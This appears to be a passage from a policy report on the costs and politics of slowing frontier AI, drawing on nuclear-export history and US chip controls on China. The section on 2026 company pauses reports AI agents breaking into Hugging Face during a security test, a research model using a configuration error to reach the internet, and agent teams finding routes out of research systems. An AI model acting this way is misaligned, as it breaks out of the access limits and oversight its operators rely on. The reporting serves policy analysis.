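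The claim about existing models is more modest and has better support. Most firms still use AI very little, so they could gain from current models for some time before needing better ones. Invesco agrees that current models are good enough to benefit the economy, and expects the same abilities to become cheaper as developers copy them into smaller models. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a future in which progress slows and widespread adoption still brings a "modest economic uplift", though many workers lose their jobs.

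If this is right, a pause would cost the least in its first years. Suppose AI would add 1.5 points to growth, and adopting existing models could deliver 1 point of that. In a $30 trillion economy, being a year behind on new models would cost $150 billion a year instead of $450 billion. The cost would rise as firms found most of the profitable uses for the models they had. Nobody has measured how long that would take.

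Critics of Plan A have focused on its politics. The Semafor column compares it to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside personal interest and greed, and calls brave leadership scarcer than AI chips. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that the story assumes politicians will share the authors' view of AI within two years.

The economics are also open to doubt. According to a footnote to the scenario, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold in the 2030s, which requires growth of roughly 70% a year. If that is far too high, there will be much less wealth to share under the plan, and it will be harder to win over people who lose their jobs. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, concedes that none of it matters much if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s. But governments would then also lose little by accepting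 the limits.

Slowing AI too much also carries risks, according to Astral Codex Ten. Agreements seldom last, and the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project assumes that a cheating government could hide about 1.5% of its chips, which might be enough to produce a dangerous system after about a decade. A longer delay also prolongs people's exposure to pandemics, wars and diseases that better AI might prevent. These are reasons to give a pause an end date, which would also reduce its economic cost.

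Rapid growth under an agreement would require new limits. If one side's economy grew much faster than the other's, the slower side might fear defeat, so Plan A confines AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan against the charge that it requires mass surveillance, but accepts that governments might also have to ration consumer chips, or have them redesigned so that nobody could train AI on them, if production reached about twice its current level.

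## Who owns the technology and who would bear a limit

Two limits that cost a country the same amount can meet very different resistance, depending on who pays. Suppose an AI limit costs five companies $20 billion each, and 130 million households each value the added safety at $1,000. The country gains $30 billion overall. But each company would lose enough to justify hiring hundreds of lobbyists to fight the limit, while a household has little reason to spend an evening supporting it.

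A limit on AI would hurt developers, chip makers, their investors and the regions that depend on them, and most of them already have lobbyists. Everyone would share the benefit, a lower risk of disaster. The economist Mancur Olson analysed this kind of imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In the United States, by contrast, the government owned nuclear technology at first.

### State monopoly and private investment

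The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of the country's fissile material and of nearly every plant that could produce it in quantity. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran some of these plants, but only as contractors. When Baruch offered that year to put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority, there were hardly any private owners to object.

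The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private industry. Utilities could now own reactors with a licence, but the government leased them the fuel until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership of it. Private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a major accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore required operators of large reactors to buy the $60 million of cover then available, provided up to $500 million more in public money, and capped liability at the combined total. Because utilities depended on the federal government for licences, fuel and insurance, officials could restrain them by withholding any of these.

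Private companies developed frontier AI, and American developers have never needed a federal licence to train a model. Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Within two weeks the company had joined an MSCI share index, so people with savings in funds that track the index will own part of it. Each such flotation increases the number of voters who would lose money if frontier AI were limited.

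The legal default may matter as much as ownership. After 1946, no company could have built a power reactor unless Congress changed the law, whereas AI companies can keep training larger models unless Congress acts to stop them. Opponents of an AI limit therefore only have to block a law, which is usually easier than passing one.

State ownership does not guarantee restraint either, because a government agency can protect its budget as stubbornly as a company protects its profits. France and the Soviet Union built both reactors and bombs through state bodies, and the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission promoted the technology it was supposed to regulate.

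If Olson's reasoning applies to AI, we would expect companies to campaign against limits and usually win, and politicians to drop rules that would hurt a few large firms. Companies accepting costly limits on themselves, or voters passing limits over well-financed opposition, would be evidence against it. Executives' public statements are weak evidence because executives lose little by making them.

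### Why a firm may want a limit only if its rivals share it

We cannot infer from a company's support for a law whether it will hold back without one. The table gives invented payoffs for two AI companies, with the company's own payoff first. Each earns 10 if both develop at full speed, and 8 if both hold back and sell their next models later. A company that holds back alone earns 4, while its rival wins its customers and earns 15. A disaster caused by either company would hurt both, so we subtract from each company's earnings an expected loss of 4 if both develop at full speed, 2 if only one does, and nothing if neither does.

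| | Rival holds back | Rival presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 8, 8 | 2, 13 |
| Firm presses ahead | 13, 2 | 6, 6 |

Each firm gains by pressing ahead whatever its rival does. It gets 13 instead of 8 if the rival holds back, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival presses ahead. Both firms therefore press ahead and get 6, although both would prefer the 8 they would get if both held back. A law that bound both would raise each firm's payoff by 2, while a promise to hold back alone would lower its payoff by 4, so an executive can sincerely ask for the law and still refuse to make the promise.

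The result depends on how dangerous the companies think their work is. If the expected loss when both press ahead were 1 instead of 4, each would get 9, and both would oppose even a shared limit. A firm might also hold back alone if its own models were likely to cause damage it would have to pay for. A law that bound only the rival would give a firm the most, 13, so a company may support limits to restrain its competitors.

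### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's decision in February is consistent with the table. According to press reports at the time, the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The revised pledge requires the company to give up much less than the original did, because it applies only when the company is comfortably ahead.

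OpenAI's behaviour later in the year is harder to reconcile with the theory. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, reporting "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the inference being monitored.

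In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found routes to the internet through previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a pilot review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

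OpenAI also shelved, at least for a time, the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the model as one the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These pauses cost OpenAI money and bound no one else, so they count against a simple version of the theory. But they were short, and they followed incidents that exposed the company to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so a firm that cared only about its own interests might have done the same.

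On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next flagship model from November until at least January, though no incident had preceded the decision. UA.News reports that he wanted stronger safeguards first, that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, and that he might extend the delay. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time. Its shares rose 16% that day, so investors did not seem to mind.

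A six-week delay is a small sacrifice, but under the payoffs in the table above, a company should not volunteer for even that. Amodei may fear his own models more than those payoffs reflect. He may also hope to persuade legislators, who have more reason to believe an executive who has already given something up.

### The laws the companies asked for

Amodei first called for a slower pace in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed the idea within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI was among those who agreed. In his November essay, Amodei went further and asked Congress for a law.

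Under his proposal, companies would assess risks before each training run, and government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models and could block dangerous ones. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, with some exceptions for safety work. The law would also stop companies from training or releasing models above set capability levels without matching safeguards.

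Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours, proposing to limit how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence and to raise the limit as safety methods improved. They did not say what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

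David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, calls Anthropic's approach regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Amodei wants the law to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to set the threshold. A low threshold could burden start-ups and developers of free models, while a high one would mainly burden Anthropic and its largest rivals.

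The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, but AI has become a prominent political issue, and businesses lose influence as public attention grows. Capture would be difficult for these reasons, but companies could still attempt it.

In the same article, the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that a slowdown would suit AI developers financially, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors can see a clearer route to profit if that spending slows. Anthropic's accounts make this plausible, because a pause in training would free chips for customers it could not otherwise serve. In the table, holding back together might then earn the firms more than 10 rather than 8.

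Chip makers do not have this compensation. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the call for a slowdown, and fewer new models could mean fewer orders for his company. Olson's theory may therefore predict the suppliers' behaviour better than the developers'.

Even developers that want to slow down together may need the government's help, because an agreement between competitors to delay their products could break antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Legislation would remove the legal risk and bind companies that refused to sign an agreement.

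### The response from Washington

President Trump answered the September appeals by saying the United States would not slow down. Later that month he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and aimed to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors may find dangerous behaviour, but none of these measures limits what a company can train.

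Trump was equally firm abroad. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

His refusal fits Olson's theory, and wealthy technology investors had given large sums to his party. But some of the companies that would bear a limit were asking for one, so he was not simply doing what the industry wanted. He said he refused in order to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that is his real reason, he might refuse a limit even if the government owned every data centre.

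### China's state-guided companies

The Chinese government also rejected the slowdown proposal. China's leading developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are private companies, but they operate under much closer state direction than their American rivals. State funds invest heavily in chips, and developers must register public chatbots with the internet regulator.

Beijing has shown that it can impose large losses on private investors. It stopped the payments company Ant Group from going public in November 2020, days before what would have been the largest share sale in history. In 2021 it banned companies from tutoring schoolchildren for profit in core subjects, which wiped out much of a large industry. Lobbying by AI companies is therefore unlikely to explain its refusal to slow down. A likelier explanation is that China is behind and a shared pause might preserve the American lead, as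 the Soviet government feared the Baruch Plan would do with nuclear weapons.

American trade policy gives Beijing further reason for suspicion. Three days before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that two Chinese ministries objected. It also reports that Xi called for joint work on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control.

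The dialogue that the two governments arranged in September commits them only to exchanging views, according to statements reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement limits how states use AI, and neither country's companies have much reason to resist it.

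### Data centres on the ballot

American voters were readier to impose limits. On 3 November 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and chose new restrictions or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Other counts differ slightly. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters overall opposed the data centres. It also cites a campaign group's claim that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

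These votes are strong evidence that money does not always win, but they also fit Olson's theory. The neighbours of a data centre worry about their electricity bills, water, noise and land, and these problems affect them far more than they affect other people. They also live close together, which makes it easy to organise. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* reports that campaigners in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, needed only 212 valid signatures to put a restriction on the ballot and collected 229. Nobody faces a comparable local harm from the risk that a future model escapes control.

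Local restrictions are also a poor substitute for a limit on frontier AI. Many ban only data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, and some last for only 180 days. A 25-megawatt data centre could run nearly 18,000 H100 chips if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five and a half months at the 16-bit precision common in training, or in about half that time at lower precision. Developers can also build elsewhere, and the owners of existing data centres may gain because they face less new competition.

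Still, enough local bans could slow the growth of computing in the United States. Sunbury, Ohio, blocked a $2 billion Amazon project, and Ohio's voters chose a governor who had supported a statewide moratorium. Voters could bring about this slowdown without any agreement between companies or governments, though the bans would not apply to China.

### Money in the midterm elections

The congressional elections on the same day tested the industry's influence more directly. Two networks of super PACs, political funds that can raise unlimited sums, fought over AI regulation. Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen back Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, while Amodei backs Public First, which wants stricter ones. AI companies and their investors financed both sides, which Olson's theory does not predict for an industry facing a common threat.

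| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The success rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI funds had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. A national swing to the Democrats explains part of these losses, and White's figures do not separate AI money from cryptocurrency money.

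The other side's spending did not guarantee success either. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

Both networks became more cautious as public hostility grew. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In one exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In another survey, 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation). The 56% figure probably overstates the issue's importance, because voters in earlier polls did not rank AI among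 their main concerns, and a question about bills or jobs might have drawn a similar answer.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Democrats won control of Congress and that several of their new members campaigned against data centres or helped to write state AI laws. The new members take their seats in January 2027. To pass a binding limit over Trump's veto, the Democrats would need two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans.

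## Supplier states that gave up nuclear sales in the 1970s

In the 1970s several governments had to decide whether to block nuclear exports that their companies had already sold. Blocking a sale meant losing money and jobs at home, but it lowered the risk that a distant country would build a bomb. If a government voluntarily gave up a large order and got nothing in return, that would be good evidence that states accept commercial losses for security. A small order given up under pressure from an ally would be much weaker evidence.

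### India's test and the London meetings

In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. At the time, American companies were losing their dominance of the nuclear market. Oil prices had jumped the year before, and many developing countries wanted reactors. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, reports that France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5% in 1965–69 to 18% in 1975–79, and West Germany's from 7.5% to 20%. In July 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts for enriched uranium. Buyers began to doubt that the United States would supply them, which gave France and West Germany another reason to develop fuel technology and sell it.

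The Non-Proliferation Treaty required exporters to put safeguards on the nuclear goods they sold, but it let them sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. It did not bind France, which had refused to sign. A committee of exporters that had joined the treaty listed the goods that needed safeguards, and its members worried that France would undercut them by selling the same goods without safeguards.

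In 1975, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, organised secret talks in London among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. These talks became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), French officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and Kissinger won them over by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus.

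As a result, the seven approved weak guidelines that autumn. Suppliers were to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but the guidelines had no legal force. France opposed requiring buyers to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all their nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones. The group also left existing contracts to private talks between the governments concerned.

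Common rules also had a commercial purpose. If every supplier demands the same safeguards, none loses orders by demanding them. The exporters were in much the same position as AI companies that would accept a limit only if their rivals did too.

| Seller and buyer | Goods | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany and Brazil | Eight reactors with enrichment and reprocessing plants | United States, later joined by the Soviet Union | West Germany kept the contract |
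| France and South Korea | Reprocessing plant | United States, mainly on the buyer | South Korea cancelled in January 1976 |
| France and Pakistan | Reprocessing plant | United States, on both sides | France withdrew in 1978 |
| West Germany and Iran | Reprocessing plant | United States | West Germany dropped the plan in 1977 |
| Canada and India | Reactor equipment and technical help | Canada acted on its own | Canada ended supply in 1976 |
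| Canada and Pakistan | Fuel and parts for one reactor | Canada acted on its own | Canada ended supply in late 1976 |

### West Germany's contract with Brazil

In June 1975 Kraftwerk Union, a Siemens subsidiary, agreed to supply Brazil with eight reactors and a full set of fuel plants. The contract was worth 10–12 billion marks, more than any earlier West German export order. Gall (1976) described it as potentially the largest transfer of nuclear technology ever made to a developing country. Brazil had a military government and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

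West Germany could not easily have sold Brazil the reactors without the fuel plants, because Brazil wanted both. In *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*, American diplomats attributed Brazil's choice to its energy needs, its hopes for a nuclear industry, the appeal of being able to make a nuclear explosive, and doubts about American fuel supplies.

*From Bonn with Love* identifies three reasons the West German government wanted to sell: to strengthen the governing coalition, support the nuclear industry, and make a success of the jet-nozzle process, a West German enrichment method. Protesters were occupying reactor sites at home, so the industry needed foreign customers. The historian William Glenn Gray found that the economics and research ministries favoured a generous transfer of technology, while the foreign office wanted more restrictions.

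West German officials later complained that Washington had not stated its opposition before they signed. The Ford administration obtained a safeguards agreement. According to the Wilson Center, Brazilian officials told interviewers that this agreement went further than the treaty's own safeguards. President Carter then tried to stop the deal, but Chancellor Helmut Schmidt refused to cancel it and publicly defended the contract on commercial grounds.

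Brazil's financial troubles did more to limit the contract than Carter had. Brazil started up only one of the eight reactors, in 2000, and never built the reprocessing plant. Meanwhile, its armed forces secretly developed centrifuges. Cleary, who studied this case and three others, concluded that underlying trends generally influenced a country's decisions about making nuclear fuel more than American diplomacy did.

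### France's contracts with South Korea and Pakistan

Nuclear exports divided the French government. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, elected in May 1974, wanted better relations with Washington and tighter controls. His prime minister, Jacques Chirac, sided with the French Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to sell.

Giscard left it to the United States to press South Korea, which relied on American troops for its defence, to abandon the reprocessing plant it had ordered. According to records published by the National Security Archive, the US ambassador reported that the Koreans resented the "arm twisting", especially as Japan was free to reprocess. South Korea still cancelled the order. Sarkar explains that Giscard's government preferred buyers to cancel, because it then owed French companies no compensation and its opponents could not accuse it of giving in to Washington. South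 Korea remained a customer, ordering two French power reactors in 1980.

Pakistan was harder to persuade. It had signed a contract with a French company for a reprocessing plant in 1974, and in March 1976 France, Pakistan and the IAEA agreed on safeguards for it. Kissinger visited both countries that August to argue against the sale. Indian diplomats thought the publicity he generated made it harder for Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to back down without humiliation. Chirac publicly rejected American interference, but he resigned later that month, and Giscard set up a council to supervise nuclear exports.

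France then proposed changing the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium instead of pure plutonium. Pakistan refused, and France withdrew in 1978. By then Pakistan had most of the drawings and was also working on enrichment. In November 1978 the United States and Britain asked other suppliers to deny Pakistan sensitive equipment, according to the Wilson Center.

Sarkar documents a series of American favours that helped offset these losses for France, including a supercomputer for its nuclear weapons programme. A 1964 directive barred such help, but in May 1976 Kissinger advised Ford to make an exception, partly because it might encourage France to tighten its nuclear export controls. Washington also relaxed restrictions on French reactor sales to the Soviet Union. The documents show what the Americans hoped to gain from these favours, but they don't prove that France would have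 kept selling reprocessing plants without them.

### Canada's break with India and Pakistan

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended that cooperation two years later. It also asked Pakistan, which had a Canadian reactor in Karachi, to accept wider safeguards. When Pakistan refused, Canada stopped sending fuel and spare parts.

In 1977 Canada went further and halted uranium shipments to Western Europe and Japan until they accepted stricter terms. These customers paid well and posed little risk, so this may be the clearest example of a supplier risking money for a security rule without compensation. But Canada could expect most of the business to return, and shipments resumed within about a year.

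The cut-offs inconvenienced India and Pakistan but did not stop them. India finished a half-built reactor itself, and by 1980 Pakistan was making its own fuel for its reactor in Karachi.

West Germany was also willing to supply what Canada had refused. After Canada and the United States denied India compressors for a plant making heavy water, which Canadian-type reactors need, India turned to Borsig, a West Berlin company that made the same type under licence. West Germany approved the sale in July 1975, but Borsig also needed permission from the American, British and French authorities in West Berlin, so Washington could delay the sale. In 1977 West Germany amended its export rules to cover such compressors, but officials also considered letting Borsig make them outside Berlin, where the Allies could not veto the sale.

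West German officials could point out that the Americans had been inconsistent. In January 1975, Kissinger had approved the American company Union Carbide's sale of parts for an Indian heavy-water plant.

### The end of reprocessing exports

At a London meeting in June 1976, France supported an American proposal for lasting restraint in enrichment and reprocessing exports, while West Germany hesitated because of its contract with Brazil, according to the Wilson Center. In December 1976, France announced that it would not authorise any new sales of reprocessing plants. West Germany followed in June 1977, giving up its planned sale to Iran but exempting Brazil.

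The suppliers gave up less by making these promises than it seemed. Sarkar reports that some senior officials in Bonn already thought American opposition would make any future sale impossible. France kept its reprocessing plant at La Hague and sold reprocessing services to foreign utilities. Customers with their own plants would have needed La Hague less, so the ban suited French commercial interests fairly well.

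In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing of spent fuel in the United States, which left the owners of a nearly finished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, with no use for it. He hoped other countries would follow, and launched an international study of the fuel cycle that October, but France, Britain and Japan continued to reprocess. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but no American company has opened a commercial reprocessing plant since. Uranium was cheap enough that plutonium fuel made little economic sense, so the deferral probably cost the industry less than companies claimed.

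The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards and to get American consent before passing on material of American origin. The thesis *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* attributes the worldwide controversy over the law partly to the United States having acted alone. Developing countries and nuclear companies had already objected to Carter's policy at a conference in Iran in 1977. Buyers thought suppliers' restrictions broke the promise of peaceful technology in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

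American exporters complained that such rules sent their customers to foreign competitors. Buyers did have alternatives, but American firms had lost Brazil's order three years before the Act. The United States had already damaged confidence by suspending fuel contracts in 1974, and by the end of the decade few countries were ordering reactors from anyone.

### What the orders were worth

Brazil's order equalled about 5% of West Germany's 1975 exports, which were worth roughly 220 billion marks. Spread over 15 years of construction, it would have added only 0.3–0.4% to exports each year. But the order was vital to Kraftwerk Union because West German demand for reactors was falling. A diplomatic report that Sarkar quotes described a sudden shortage of new orders by 1978.

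Pakistan's reprocessing plant was a much smaller deal. At $150 million, a price often given at the time, it would have been about 0.2% of France's exports in 1978. French nuclear firms also had plenty of other work, because the government had decided in 1974 to order thirteen large reactors within two years, although Sarkar describes the French home market as saturated. The South Korean plant was probably worth even less.

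Canada had lent India about C$40 million, equal to around 0.1% of Canadian exports in 1976, for the reactor that Canada left unfinished. Because Canada had financed the work itself, it gave up less revenue than if it had cancelled a commercial order. The disputed uranium shipments mattered more, though Canada only postponed most of those sales.

The governments gave up the smaller orders and kept the largest one, as we would expect if they cared about security but would forgo only modest sales for it. Six cases are too few to establish this, and the cases also differed in ways other than contract value.

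### Why suppliers gave way

American pressure explains South Korea's decision well. Miller argued in a 2014 article that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from seeking the bomb. West Germany's refusal is puzzling because it also relied on American troops. Sarkar attributes the refusal to Washington having little to offer Bonn in exchange and to West German industry having powerful supporters in government. Washington also had to consider the wider alliance before threatening a country it needed against the Soviet Union.

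Fear of proliferation best explains Canada's behaviour, as Canadians did not want to repeat the mistake they had made with India. The same fear had some influence on Giscard in France. In West Germany, American officials found little concern that exports might help buyers build weapons. J. Samuel Walker's 2001 history of the American controversy over nuclear exports covers the fear of proliferation within the United States, including the dispute over reprocessing.

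Coe and Vaynman (2015) offer a broader explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. They argue that the superpowers colluded to force some countries to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that this was feasible because most others complied voluntarily. Soviet participation in the London talks is consistent with this. But the theory mainly concerns countries that might build weapons rather than their suppliers, and West Germany kept its Brazilian contract although both superpowers objected.

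Suppliers could give up selling reprocessing plants more easily because the weak economics of reprocessing kept the market small, and they could still sell reactors, which were worth far more. West Germany's deal with Brazil was the exception. Brazil treated the reactors and fuel plants as one package, so West Germany could have lost the whole order by refusing part of it.

### American chips for China

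The nearest current equivalent is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips from China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* dates the first broad restrictions to October 2022. The Trump administration has since both tightened and loosened them.

| Date | Change | Effect on Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China | Tighter |
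| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce President Biden's worldwide licensing rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales permitted again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the April 2025 halt and expected to lose $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. Sales to China had brought in $17 billion, or 13% of Nvidia's revenue, in the previous financial year. That sum equals about 0.5% of American exports of goods and services, although many of Nvidia's chips go directly from Asian factories to customers and do not count as American exports. The administration reversed the halt three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

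The H200 rule limited shipments to China to half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use and required the chips to pass independent tests in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The government also collected a 25% tariff on them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

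The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the government had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and similar chips requested. Far fewer reached China. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

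The Chinese government caused much of the shortfall by restricting imports, because it wanted companies to buy domestic chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese companies had to keep outside the mainland most of the chips they could buy under American licences. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, but then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Sales at that rate all year would have made up only about 2% of the $410 billion in revenue that analysts expected for its financial year.

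### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could get around the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, especially Malaysia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing and smuggling another 22%.

A rule issued on 16 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to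 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products. That exemption may be hard to enforce because companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance develop advanced AI alongside their commercial services.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That would be 11–15% of the revenue analysts expected this year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the company had enough unfilled orders elsewhere to avoid any loss of total revenue. Nvidia has reason to reassure investors, but Jefferies' figure measures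 only lost Chinese demand, and Nvidia could sell the same chips to customers already waiting for them.

As of early December 2026, American companies can still apply for licences to sell H200s to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said no further restrictions are needed. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips. Nvidia opposes the requirement, although it has already built the technology to do it. China has promised countermeasures without saying what they will be.

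### Restraining a rival or oneself

The United States has accepted some commercial losses to keep chips from China, but this is poor evidence that it would limit its own AI. The controls restrain a rival and may help American developers, who can rent computing power that Chinese companies have to give up. A limit on the size of training runs would restrict those American developers.

Most of the nuclear export decisions have this limitation too. France and West Germany stopped selling reprocessing plants abroad but continued their own nuclear programmes. Carter's deferral of reprocessing is closer to a limit on frontier AI because it stopped work at home, but it lasted only four years. It also concerned a technology with doubtful profits, while American AI companies already have more customers than they can serve.

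## Telling a threatening AI project from a commercial one

A government that wants to stop a rival's dangerous AI work, by treaty or by threat, has to find that work among many ordinary projects. The argument's fourth premise is that governments can't do this, because a bid for dominance looks like normal business from the outside.

### What a rival can see

Satellites can photograph data centres and their power lines, and trade records give a rough count of the chips a country buys. Job advertisements and published papers reveal something about a company's plans, and anyone can test the products it sells. Spies can learn more. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undisclosed flaw in iPhone software or the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies.

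Each of these observations has an ordinary explanation.

| Visible from outside | Commercial explanation | Possible sign of a bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power supply | Customers want more computing | The owner builds underground |
| Chip purchases | Sales are growing, or the company fears a shortage | The company buys far more chips than its customers could use |
| Hiring and publications | Competitors want the same engineers | Leading researchers stop publishing or move to secret work |
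| Products on sale | New models appear when they are ready | Better models stop appearing while the data centres keep growing |

Underground construction is probably the clearest sign of a threatening project. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre, and few customers would pay for the delay. But a government that merely feared sabotage might also build underground.

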